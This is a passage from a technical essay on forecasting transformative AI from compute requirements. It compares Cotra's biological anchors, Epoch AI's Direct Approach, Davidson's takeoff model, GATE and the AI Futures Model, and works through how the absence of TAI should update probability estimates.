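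Those bounds are less secure than they look. At 10^15 FLOP/s and about 100 watts, a human body uses 10^-13 joules per FLOP. At that rate, a billion years of Erdil's energy supply would support about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, so the lower figures must include further deductions of about six orders of magnitude. The bounds also exclude the energy needed to simulate an environment, which could be more than the original events used.

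People can observe only a history in which intelligence evolved, even if it rarely evolves on planets like the Earth. If evolution was lucky, a developer might have to repeat it many times to get the same result. Erdil estimated that this adds at most six orders of magnitude to the compute needed. He also argued that the abilities relevant to general intelligence all appeared within the last ten million years, which suggests that they were not especially hard to evolve and that luck might add nothing to the estimate.

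Other considerations suggest that less compute is needed. Cotra thought developers could improve on natural selection, but she left the median at 10^41 to compensate roughly for anything she had failed to count. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, argued that modern training methods are so much more efficient than evolution that the anchor should have a weight of only 3%.

For forecasts of the next few decades, the anchor's weight matters more than its location. In the bell-curve version, raising its median by six orders of magnitude leaves the probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough at about 50%, because the anchor contributed only 0.2 points. Cutting its weight to 3% and dividing the difference proportionally among the other five anchors raises the probability to 54%. The location matters more for very large amounts of compute. Raising the median to 10^47 lowers the probability that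 10^41 FLOP is enough from 82% to 77%.

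## How have models since 2023 set the distribution?

Cotra's distribution is wide largely because she could not tell which biological process a training run most resembles. Later modellers have mostly kept her comparison between required and available compute, but they disagree about how to estimate the requirement. Some base it on measurements of existing AI systems instead of on the brain, while others keep Cotra's estimate and model what happens as AI development approaches it.

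### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They assume that if an expert can't distinguish a model's scientific writing from a scientist's, the model is at least as competent as the scientist. They estimate the compute needed to train a model that could fool an expert for long enough.

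The estimate relies on the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error, d = A/N^α + B/D^β, measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities. It is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who knows those probabilities. The judge needs about 1.8/d tokens to become 90% sure that a model wrote the text.

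Human judges are slower. If a person needs s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, the number of tokens the person needs is

k = 1.8 s/d.

The forecaster chooses k and s, solves for d, and uses the scaling law to find the compute that would bring d down to that level. Epoch AI later published an interactive version with these inputs:

| Input | Distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|
| k, tokens an expert should need | Lognormal, 80% between 2,000 and 222,000 | Staff poll, guided by the length of a scientific paper |
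| s, human slowdown | Lognormal, median 53, 70% between 10 and 290 | Staff poll |
| A and B | Normal, standard deviation 25 | Chinchilla study, with added uncertainty |
| α and β | Normal, centred on 0.34 and 0.28, standard deviation 0.05 | Chinchilla study, with added uncertainty |

The median for k is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers. With the median slowdown, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens. Under the published Chinchilla law, a model that good would take roughly 10^35 FLOP to train. A Monte Carlo simulation turns this single figure into a distribution.

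The distribution is extremely wide because d falls slowly as compute grows. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, d is proportional to C^-0.154, so a model needs about 6.5 more OOMs of compute to write ten times as much text before the expert notices. The staff's uncertainty about k and s has a combined standard deviation of only 1.1 OOMs, but multiplying it by 6.5 gives a standard deviation of 7 OOMs for compute. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's distribution for spanning more than 20 OOMs, yet the central 90% of their own covers about 23. They can fairly reply that experiments could measure s directly, whereas no experiment can show which biological process is the right comparison.

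Their original report treated the scaling law as exact. Letting the exponents vary, as the interactive version does, raises the standard deviation to about 8 OOMs. This increase is probably somewhat exaggerated. Lowering β from 0.28 to 0.23 with B fixed raises the central requirement by about four OOMs. If B also falls, so that the law still matches a model trained on as much data as Chinchilla, the requirement rises by only about 1.4 OOMs. The published description doesn't mention any such link between the constants.

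The scaling law's constants may also be wrong. Epoch AI tried to replicate the Chinchilla fit in 2024 and found that DeepMind's published law did not match the data. In *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI scenarios, put Epoch AI's corrected constants into the notebook that accompanied the original report, which lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. The notebook differs from the interactive version, so this result indicates the size of the effect rather than a new official estimate.

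### From an upper bound to an estimate

The Direct Approach gives an upper bound because a model can be competent without imitating people. A program that plays Go very well may be easy to distinguish from a human player. Developers might likewise find a way to automate science that takes less compute than copying scientists' writing token by token, or AI might transform the economy without automating science first.

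Epoch AI calls the bound "soft" because it is reasonably confident, but not certain, that the requirement lies below it. That confidence depends partly on whether the scaling law, which comes from general internet text, also applies to scientific text, which could be harder to imitate. It also depends on whether the law holds for models trained with many orders of magnitude more compute than those DeepMind measured.

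To turn the bound into an estimate, Epoch AI moves every value towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, keeping 5/7 of its distance in OOMs:

log R = 25 + (5/7) × (log U − 25),

where U is the bound and the logarithms are to base ten. A bound of 10^32 FLOP becomes an estimate of 10^30, and a bound of 10^39 becomes 10^35. The central value of 10^35 falls to about 10^32. Epoch AI separately reduces the probability of requirements near or below 10^25 FLOP, because runs of that size had not produced TAI.

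The formula also cuts the standard deviation from about 8 OOMs to about 6, which is questionable because nobody knows how far the true requirement lies below the bound. Subtracting an independent, uncertain gap would make the distribution slightly wider. A larger reduction for higher bounds makes some sense, since developers would have more reason and more room to look for alternatives if imitation needed 10^50 FLOP. But the factor of 5/7 is a judgement about how successful they would be, and no new measurement supports the narrowing.

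### Barnett's distribution by judgement

Barnett gave his personal view a few months later in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. His distribution is centred on about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. A bell curve with that centre and width would have 90% of its probability between 10^27 and 10^37 FLOP.

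Barnett set this curve by judgment rather than calculating it from a list of inputs. He took the Direct Approach as significant evidence that fewer than 10^35 FLOP would be enough, after allowing for the simplicity of internet text. He then moved his centre down by a few orders of magnitude because that figure is an upper bound. The resulting curve is less than half as wide as the original Direct Approach distribution. Readers can't check the narrowing step by step, but Barnett openly presents it as his opinion.

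His quantity also differs from R, the minimum requirement, because he defines it as the size of the largest training run in the year before TAI arrives, assuming that nobody acts to delay TAI. He dates TAI by its effects, such as world output rising 30% above its previous peak within a year. If those effects appeared three years after the run that made TAI possible, and the largest runs grew by one OOM of effective compute a year, his definition would give a figure two OOMs above that run. Unlike R, however, his quantity is something people could observe.

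One commenter objected that the Direct Approach distribution, which peaks near 10^35 FLOP, was far too high. GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, so the peak implied five more jumps of two orders of magnitude, each as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The commenter thought a peak two jumps away, at 10^29 FLOP, was more reasonable, partly because imitating people seemed an inefficient way to train powerful AI.

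Barnett answered that his centre was 10^32 and that better algorithms probably made the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 worth three OOMs of effective compute. By that measure his centre was 2.3 jumps away, close to the commenter's two. Their estimates looked similar when counted in "GPT-sized jumps" but differed by three OOMs of compute, because they disagreed about the size of a jump. Barnett's curve gives about a 16% chance that 10^29 FLOP would be enough, while the commenter considered that amount the most likely requirement.

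### Davidson's range of capabilities

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, mostly accepts Cotra's answer. His Full Takeoff Model uses her distribution for the requirement, along with her assumptions about algorithms and development time. His median is 10^36 FLOP, an order of magnitude above her median of about 10^35, because his milestone is more demanding than transformative AI. It requires AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a professional. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson calls the figure "pretty large".

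His main addition is a second uncertain quantity, which he calls the effective FLOP gap. This is how much more compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. His central estimate is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In his best-guess scenario, AI trained with 10^32 effective FLOP can perform 20% of tasks, and AI trained with 10^36 can perform all of them.

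Davidson estimates the gap from several kinds of evidence, none of it strong:

| Evidence | Suggested gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 used about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | About 5 OOMs |
| People with larger brains have slightly higher IQs on average, and humans have larger brains than chimpanzees | About 2 OOMs |
| Companies have to reorganise work before they can automate part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
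| Some tasks may need training with feedback after months instead of seconds | More than 5 OOMs |

The compute needed for full automation limits how large the gap between 20% and full automation can be. Davidson thought 10^27 effective FLOP would not be enough for AI to perform 20% of tasks, so if full automation needed only 10^30 FLOP, the gap would have to be less than three orders of magnitude (OOMs). Sampling the gap and the full-automation requirement separately would sometimes imply that AI should already have automated 20% of cognitive work. Excluding these incompatible combinations reduces the median gap in his simulation from four OOMs to about 3.3.

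The second quantity in Davidson's model makes the uncertainty more realistic, because AI can have large economic effects before it meets the full compute requirement. But it doesn't narrow the uncertainty about that requirement. Davidson's model starts from the same estimates of the brain and evolution as Cotra's anchors, so an error in those anchors would carry over.

### GATE's adjustable requirement

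Epoch AI's economic model GATE also assumes that AI automates more tasks as effective compute grows. Users can change the amount needed for full automation (*GATE*, 2025). In the basic version, the requirement is a single value, and a hypothetical planner who knows exactly how compute translates into automation decides how much to invest. A user who is unsure of the requirement has to try several values and weigh the results.

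An optional setting makes the investors uncertain too. They start with beliefs about how much automation a given amount of compute will bring, and revise them as they see results. Unlike a forecaster's uncertainty, theirs affects what happens inside the model. Investors who doubt that a very expensive training run will pay off may spend less, so compute grows more slowly.

The distribution over R can therefore influence the supply C(t). Investors would probably pay at once for a ten-billion-dollar run if they knew it would automate most work, but some would wait if they gave it a 20% chance. Models that project spending from past trends include this caution only to the extent that those trends already reflect it, and they miss any sudden change in spending when investors learn more about the requirement.

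### Extrapolating from what AI can do

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that the performance of current systems is now better evidence about the compute requirement than comparisons with the brain. Its first major milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. This milestone is less demanding than TAI, so it should require less compute.

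The December 2025 version relies on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would take to do the coding tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. The forecaster relates past horizons to effective compute, guesses what horizon an automated coder would need, and estimates the compute requirement, still in FLOP, from that horizon.

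The necessary horizon is very uncertain. Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, asks whether completing one-month tasks 80% of the time would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to reach 100 years. These differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, while effective compute grows by one OOM a year, ten doublings correspond to about 3.4 OOMs. That is much less than the 13 OOMs between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors, partly because the milestone is closer to what AI can already do.

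The forecast also depends on the shape of the trend. The developers expect each doubling to take less effective compute than the one before, because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. If the first doubling took a third of an OOM and each later one took 10% less than the last, infinitely many doublings would take only 3.3 OOMs. The choice between one month and 100 years would then matter less, but the forecast would depend heavily on the 10% figure, which is hard to estimate from a short record.

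In its mid-2026 update, AI Futures Project acknowledged these problems and added two other ways of setting the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that seems appropriate for an automated coder. The other gets the most weight and uses coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, it will grow by about 1.8 OOMs in that time. The full model also allows for changes in the growth of compute and for AI's contribution to research.

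Each forecaster gives weights to the three methods, and the model combines the results in a mixture, much as Cotra combined her anchors. The methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for extra confidence. This reason seems fairly weak, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and used the same projections of compute, and a shared error would make the mixture too narrow. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but might still have favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

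The updated model normally displays the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, instead of effective compute. This changes the units more than the method, since each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points. But AI Futures Project gives a more fundamental reason for the change: treating training compute as the one number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught". Defining effective compute also requires some measure of capability, because researchers have to decide when an old algorithm and a new one perform equally well.

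Newer evidence has not removed the central difficulty, which is working out how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate. Cotra used biology to answer that question, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) still identifies it as one of two main uncertainties, along with how to measure algorithmic progress.

### The distributions compared

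The central values in the table are not directly comparable. Barnett's 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms would be between about 2 × 10^32 and 3 × 10^33 with 2020 algorithms, depending on whether algorithmic efficiency grew by 30% or tripled each year. Davidson's median would still be at least 300 times as high as the converted figure, partly because his milestone is more demanding. The figures for the Direct Approach are calculated from its published inputs and do not include the adjustment for the absence of TAI.

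| Model | Quantity | Shape | Central value | Width | Source of the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, upper bound | Compute needed to imitate scientific writing, 2023 algorithms | Roughly lognormal | 10^35 FLOP | Standard deviation of 7 to 8 OOMs | Staff estimates, which the scaling law magnifies, and uncertain exponents |
| Direct Approach, estimate | Compute needed for TAI, 2023 algorithms | The upper bound, rescaled by 5/7 | 10^32 FLOP | Standard deviation of 5 to 6 OOMs | As above, with a judgement about cheaper methods |
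| Barnett's framework | Largest run in the year before TAI, 2023 algorithms | Bell curve over OOMs | 10^32 FLOP | Standard deviation of 3 OOMs | Personal judgement |
| Full Takeoff Model | Compute needed for all cognitive tasks, 2020 algorithms | Cotra's mixture | 10^36 FLOP | About 22 OOMs in total | Cotra's anchors and weights |
| GATE | Effective compute needed for full automation | Single adjustable value | The user's choice | None in the basic version | Investors' beliefs, if the user includes them |
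| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Effective compute needed for an automated coder | Simulation based on time horizons | Depends on the forecaster | About 3.4 OOMs between horizons of one month and 100 years, on a steady trend | The necessary horizon and the shape of the trend |
| AI Futures Model, mid-2026 | Effective compute needed for an automated coder | Mixture of three methods | Depends on the forecaster | Depends on the forecaster | Estimates of uplift, revenue and time horizons, and the weights |

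## What if no amount of scaling would be enough?

A bell curve like Barnett's puts all of its probability on finite amounts of compute, so using it means treating it as certain that enough scaling would work. Many AI researchers doubt this. Current methods might stop improving before they reach TAI, however much compute developers used.

A forecaster can allow for this by holding back a probability q, the unreachable mass, for the case in which no relevant amount of compute would produce TAI with the stated methods. The probabilities of the finite requirements then add up to 1 − q. If F(c) is the probability that c FLOP would be enough, assuming that some reachable amount would be, then

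P(R ≤ c) = (1 − q) × F(c).

This can never exceed 1 − q, however large c becomes.

### Cotra's 10%

Cotra's q is the 10% probability that she did not assign to any of her six anchors. It covers both methods that would need far more compute than evolution used and methods that would never work. She had no way to estimate how much more compute would be needed, so she drew an arbitrary "dummy distribution" on her graph to make the total probability come to one. The dummy distribution has no effect on her dates, because she assumes that in this case TAI does not arrive this century. She calls this assumption somewhat conservative.

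She has two other reasons for a low figure besides the ways developers could improve on evolution. The first is how far AI had come with so little compute. By one of her estimates, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than animal nervous systems did in a single second of evolution. If AI needed as much compute as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. The second is that the training run in question is almost 20 OOMs larger than anything affordable in 2020. Hardly any experts have considered what such a run could do, so she sees little basis for confidence that it would fail. Even someone very pessimistic about machine learning could accept that it might work.

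That last reason is an argument against a high q, but it doesn't point to 10% in particular.

The table changes only q and keeps the rest of her forecast. The values of q include 25%, which she considers defensible, and 50%, which she does not.

| q | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 50% | 82% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| 25% | 7% | 39% | 65% |
| 50% | 4% | 26% | 43% |

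A larger q cuts every probability in a row by the same proportion, but distant years lose the most percentage points. It can also make the median much later. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's median as 2052. With q at 25%, the median moves to the 2060s, and with q at 50%, there is no median date this century.

### How failure raises q

Suppose developers have tried every amount of compute up to some level without producing TAI. If current methods can't work, this failure was certain. If they can, its probability was 1 − F, where F is the share of the finite distribution that developers have already covered. Bayes' rule then gives a new value for q:

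q' = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − F)).

With q = 0.1 and F = 0.3, q' is 0.1/0.73, or about 0.14. In the bell-curve version of Cotra's mixture, F reaches 0.3 at about 10^32 FLOP. The next table uses the same curves at other levels.

| Compute tried without success | F | New q, starting from 10% | From 25% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 16% | 12% | 28% | 54% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 55% | 20% | 43% | 69% |
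| 10^39 FLOP | 83% | 39% | 66% | 85% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 91% | 56% | 79% | 92% |

If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since 2020, the largest runs of 2026 are close to the top row. The absence of TAI so far is therefore only weak evidence against current methods, and someone who started at 10% should have changed their estimate by about two percentage points.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, work through the same calculation for a letter that has an 80% chance of being somewhere in an eight-drawer desk. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk is 67%, and after seven it is 33%. But the chance that it is in the *next* drawer rises from 10% at the start to 17% and then 33%. Similarly, if a forecaster spreads the finite probability evenly over OOMs, each failed OOM raises both q and the chance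 that the next one will be enough.

How fast q grows depends on the shape of the rest of the distribution. In the online discussion *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), one contributor started with a 90% belief that AI is possible and spread its arrival evenly over the years 2000 to 2100. If no AI has appeared by 2070, this belief falls to 73%. Another contributor used a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. The belief then falls to 17%, because almost all of the curve's probability lies before 2070.

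If q, the probability that no amount of scaling would be enough, starts at 10%, failure at 10^38 FLOP would raise it to 83% with Barnett's curve but only to 33% with Cotra's wider mixture, ignoring the difference in base years. A forecaster with a narrow distribution must therefore be ready to give up on current methods fairly quickly.

The formula also assumes that an adequate amount of compute would already have produced TAI. But developers may have had enough compute for only a few months, or used it on the wrong tasks. F should therefore include only amounts that competent researchers have had a fair chance to use.

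### Reasons for a larger q

Jennifer Lin's *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022) questions whether existing architectures would scale to human-level AI. Part of her argument concerns feedforward networks, a simple type in which information passes through once, with no memory. A well-known theorem shows that a large enough feedforward network can represent almost any function, but not that training would find the right one. For example, a network trained to add numbers of a certain length may fail on numbers one digit longer. When a reader objected that other kinds of network were available in 2020, Lin agreed that she had not shown that those would fail too, so this part of her argument gives only a reason for doubt.

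Her other argument is more damaging to Cotra's estimate because it concerns the evolution anchor. To repeat evolution's search on a computer, researchers must first specify which designs the search will consider. Lin argues that nobody knows how to define this space broadly enough to include a general intelligence but narrowly enough that a search using as much computation as evolution did would find one.

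Developers might select for intelligence directly rather than copy evolution literally, but they would need to know which biology is irrelevant and can be left out. If Lin is right, evolution's total compute is not a dependable upper limit. This matters for *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where Karnofsky values the anchors mainly as bounds.

A commenter on the review described the dispute as a difference in intuitions about whether the brain has some "special sauce" that current algorithms lack. Lin thought this was about 50% likely and Cotra 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous. Lin accepted the description and added that uncertainty about this one parameter may dominate the debate about dates. She seems to be right about the more distant dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s,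 and those who give later dates are now mainly people who expect the current paradigm to prove fruitless.

Surveys suggest that many researchers are closer to Lin than to Cotra. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) describes how the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers and also collected views from the wider field. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 475 people responded, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to human-level AI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel saw even in the newest systems, including poor long-term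 planning, an inability to keep learning, and no structured memory for events.

The survey's 76% is better evidence that researchers doubt scaling will succeed soon than that they think it never could, so it does not support a q above one half. Respondents were probably thinking of the scaling that companies might do, and few can have had 10^41 FLOP in mind. Someone with exactly Cotra's views could have called success "unlikely" for any run up to 10^30 FLOP, because the bell-curve version of her mixture gives a 14% chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough.

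Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, gave more specific reasons in an interview recorded in July 2026, which Wiblin (2026) summarises in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. Recent leaps in AI have come mostly in tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and training can reinforce whatever worked. Most skills can't be checked this way. An AI trained by the same method to run a café might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Ord also doubts that AI research consists only of small improvements to existing designs. It may also need rare ideas on the scale of connectionism, the proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple units, and he thinks AI has not shown that it can produce such ideas.

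Some of Ord's reasons for expecting a long wait don't concern q. For example, he expects the growth of compute to slow, which would delay C(t) without making current methods any less capable of reaching TAI. The café example could also mean that the effective horizon is long and the compute requirement is very high but finite.

Ord suggests that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may be a sign that something more is needed. The update formula gives some support for this. If effective compute kept growing about tenfold a year from its 2026 level, it would reach roughly 10^39 FLOP in 2035. If that were not enough, the probability that no amount of scaling would be enough would rise from Cotra's 10% to 39%. This is a large change, but current methods would still be more likely than not to work eventually. Ord expects compute to grow more slowly,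 in which case failure by 2035 would be weaker evidence.

### Evidence for a smaller q

The update formula uses only whether TAI exists. AI's existing capabilities are also evidence, and in 2026 much of that evidence counted against a large q. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

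Six months earlier, OpenAI had announced the first solution by a language model to a fairly well-known open problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. This pace surprised many people. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

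These results make it hard to claim that current systems can't do deep, original work or sustain a very long argument. They also suggest that expert doubts about what AI can do, including those in the AAAI survey, may go out of date quickly.

These results are much weaker evidence that scaling alone would be enough. Mathematics is where automatic checking works best, so we would expect success there if Ord is right. Williams suggests that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The results also don't isolate the effect of compute, since Anthropic has credited many of its recent gains to better algorithms.

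The more surprising the results would be if current methods could never reach TAI, the more q should fall. A forecaster who thinks the results were twice as likely if current methods can eventually reach TAI should lower a q of 10% to about 5%, and a q of 50% to 33%. Someone who thinks mathematics is a special case, and that the results were about equally likely either way, should hardly change q. A moderate reduction seems justified, because many sceptics did not expect current methods to get this far even in mathematics. Comparable success in work that is slow and hard to score would justify a larger reduction.

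### If current methods fail

Even if current methods can't reach TAI, someone may invent others that can. Let N(t) be the probability that by year t a developer could build TAI with a new method, given that current ones will never work. The full forecast is then

P(t) = (1 − q) × F(C(t)) + q × N(t).

Cotra's assumption amounts to setting N(t) to zero until 2100. If N(2100) were 50% instead, her forecast for 2100 would rise from 78% to 83%, and the forecast with q at 50% would rise from 43% to 68%. The gap between the two forecasts would shrink from 35 percentage points to 15, so a good part of the apparent disagreement about q comes from assuming that nothing replaces a failed method.

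Nobody has a good way to estimate N(t). A contributor to the 2011 discussion modelled AI as the result of several breakthroughs in sequence, each of which could come at any time. Suppose the full sequence takes an average of 50 years, starting in 2026. If only one breakthrough is needed, the chance of having it is 45% within 30 years and 77% by 2100. If five are needed, the chance of having them all is only 18% within 30 years but 86% by 2100. The 50 years is arbitrary, but if the average wait were that long, an N(t) of zero for the whole century would look far too low.

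### What counts as a current method?

The value of q also depends on where a forecaster draws the line between scaling an old method and inventing a new one. That line is hard to draw. For example, a forecaster could describe reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, as a new method that let language models get past their limits or as a larger application of existing methods.

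Reasoning models probably count as a 2020 method by Cotra's definition, which allows developers a few years to adapt known techniques. In her 2020 report, she described training a language model on text and code, then improving it through reinforcement learning, with rewards for code that runs without errors and passes tests. Developers have since trained reasoning models in much the same way, on a far larger scale.

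The choice of definition can make either side's claim impossible to test. Sceptics can go on saying that the old methods failed if they call every successful change a new method, and no breakthrough could count against optimists if they call every change scaling. Either side could count a model with continual learning or a structured memory as support, since developers might add these features to an otherwise familiar network.

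Cotra's solution, a base year plus a fixed period for development, is better than a list of approved techniques because people can apply it without first agreeing on what counts as a breakthrough. It also makes q depend on the base year. Developers in 2026 can still use everything available in 2020, so on the same evidence, q for 2026 methods can't be higher than q for 2020 methods. A forecaster who updates the base year but keeps Cotra's 10% implicitly assumes either that six years of new methods added nothing to the chance of success or that her original figure was too low.

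## How should the distribution change while human-level AI does not exist?

Each year without TAI is evidence about the finite compute requirements as well as the unreachable mass. If 10^24 FLOP were enough, somebody would probably have built TAI by now, so a forecaster should lower the probability of that requirement. The absence of TAI doesn't give the same reason to lower the probability of a 10^40 FLOP requirement, because no developer has come anywhere near that much compute.

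Let p(x) be the prior probability density at a requirement of x, and let L(x) be the probability of seeing no TAI so far if R were x. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

p'(x) = p(x) × L(x) / S,

where S is the total of p(x) × L(x) over every possible x. The forecaster multiplies the prior by L, adds up what is left, and divides by that sum so that the total is again one. In the simplest version, L is zero up to some cut-off and one above it. The forecaster then truncates the distribution and renormalises the rest.

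### Removing the smallest requirements

Cotra used a softer cut, setting L to zero below 10^23 FLOP (the size of AlphaStar's training run) and to one above 10^27. Between these points, L rises linearly with the number of OOMs, so it is 25% at 10^24, 50% at 10^25 and 75% at 10^26.

She justifies the truncation with what she calls an "efficient markets" argument. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and many companies could have spent much more if they had expected a large profit. At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, a run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost $100 million and a run of 10^27 would have cost $10 billion. If one of the cheaper runs could have produced TAI, she would expect some company to have trained it already, or at least to have trained models with massive economic effects. She presents the truncation as a loose approximation to a proper update.

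The cut removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime anchor's distribution, about 10% in the short-horizon network's, and less than 5% in each of the others. The lifetime anchor lost the most because its median before the update was 10^27 FLOP, about 1,000 times the computation in a human upbringing. Roughly half of its probability therefore lay in the range where she reduced or removed probability.

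An anchor that loses probability in this way has also become less credible as a theory, so its weight in the mixture has to fall. If sᵢ is the share of anchor i's distribution that survives the cut, the new weight is

wᵢ' = wᵢsᵢ / Σ wⱼsⱼ.

A forecaster who renormalised each anchor separately and kept the old weights would give the lifetime anchor back its lost 30%, at higher amounts of compute. Cotra's graphs could encourage this mistake. Her plotting software gives every curve the same area, so the lifetime curve looks taller after the cut even though the anchor has become less likely, as she warns readers.

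Cotra's final weights of 5% for the lifetime anchor and 20% for the short-horizon network already allow for the losses. Working backwards through the formula gives weights of about 7% and 21% before the update. She describes the efficient-markets argument as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, but a 30% loss is a factor of only about 1.4. The difference may be loose rounding, and it may also reflect her view that technological progress is usually continuous. If the lifetime anchor were right, AI's contribution to the economy could jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions with little in between.

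### Treating each year as an attempt

Epoch AI made a similar adjustment to the Direct Approach in 2023, when the largest training run was about 10^25 FLOP. Its method has no sharp threshold. While developers are training models with C FLOP, TAI arrives at random at a rate of (C/R)^0.3 per year. If C equals R, the average wait is one year, and a run ten times smaller has about half that rate. The probability of having seen no TAI is then

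L(R) = exp(−Σ tᵢ(Cᵢ/R)^0.3),

where tᵢ is the number of years that developers spent at level Cᵢ. Epoch AI entered eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. If R is 10^25, the terms in the sum are 0.03, 0.50 and 1, so L is e^−1.53, or 22%.

| Requirement (FLOP) | L with the straight-line cut | L with random arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 10^24 | 25% | 5% |
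| 10^25 | 50% | 22% |
| 10^26 | 75% | 46% |
| 10^27 | 100% | 68% |
| 10^30 | 100% | 95% |

The first column refers to 2020 and the second to 2023, so the second includes evidence from larger runs. The random-arrival method also depends on how long developers have spent at a given scale. If they had spent five years instead of one at 10^25 FLOP, L for a requirement of 10^25 FLOP would fall from 22% to 0.4%.

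The exponent of 0.3 has a large effect just above the frontier, the most important region for near-term forecasts, although Epoch AI says that it only determines how smooth the update is. With an exponent of 1, L at 10^27 FLOP would be 99% instead of 68%, so the absence of TAI would be almost no evidence against that requirement.

### What the updates do to an even spread

Suppose a forecaster starts with a log-uniform distribution from 10^23 to 10^43 FLOP, so each of the 20 OOMs has 5% of the probability. A hard cut at 10^27 removes four OOMs, or 20% of the probability, and each of the other 16 rises to 1/16, or 6.25%. The straight-line cut removes half as much, 10%, because L averages 50% between 10^23 and 10^27. Each OOM above 10^27 therefore rises to 5%/0.9, or about 5.6%.

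| | Before | Hard cut at 10^27 | Straight-line cut | Random arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability removed | | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Left between 10^23 and 10^27 | 20% | 0% | 11% | 6% |
| Each OOM far above 10^27 | 5% | 6.25% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| P(R ≤ 10^30) | 35% | 19% | 28% | 22% |
| Median (FLOP) | 10^33 | 10^35 | 10^34 | 10^34.7 |

All three updates make low requirements less likely overall, raise the median, and make each OOM well above the frontier more likely. With a hard cut, the chance that the next OOM will be enough is one divided by the number of OOMs left. It starts at 1 in 20, rises to 1 in 16 after four failures and 1 in 10 after ten, and reaches certainty when only one OOM is left.

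Falk and colleagues give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. If the first five are empty, the sixth must contain it.

Each failure moves the median date for TAI later, even though it raises the chance that the next OOM will work. If the largest run grows by one OOM a year from 10^23 FLOP, the median date is initially ten years away. After four years of failure it is eight years away, so it has moved from year 10 to year 12. The prior already accounts for the rising chance. At the start, the chance that the fifth OOM will be the one that works is 5%, which is the 80% chance that the first four fail multiplied by the 6.25% chance that the fifth then succeeds.

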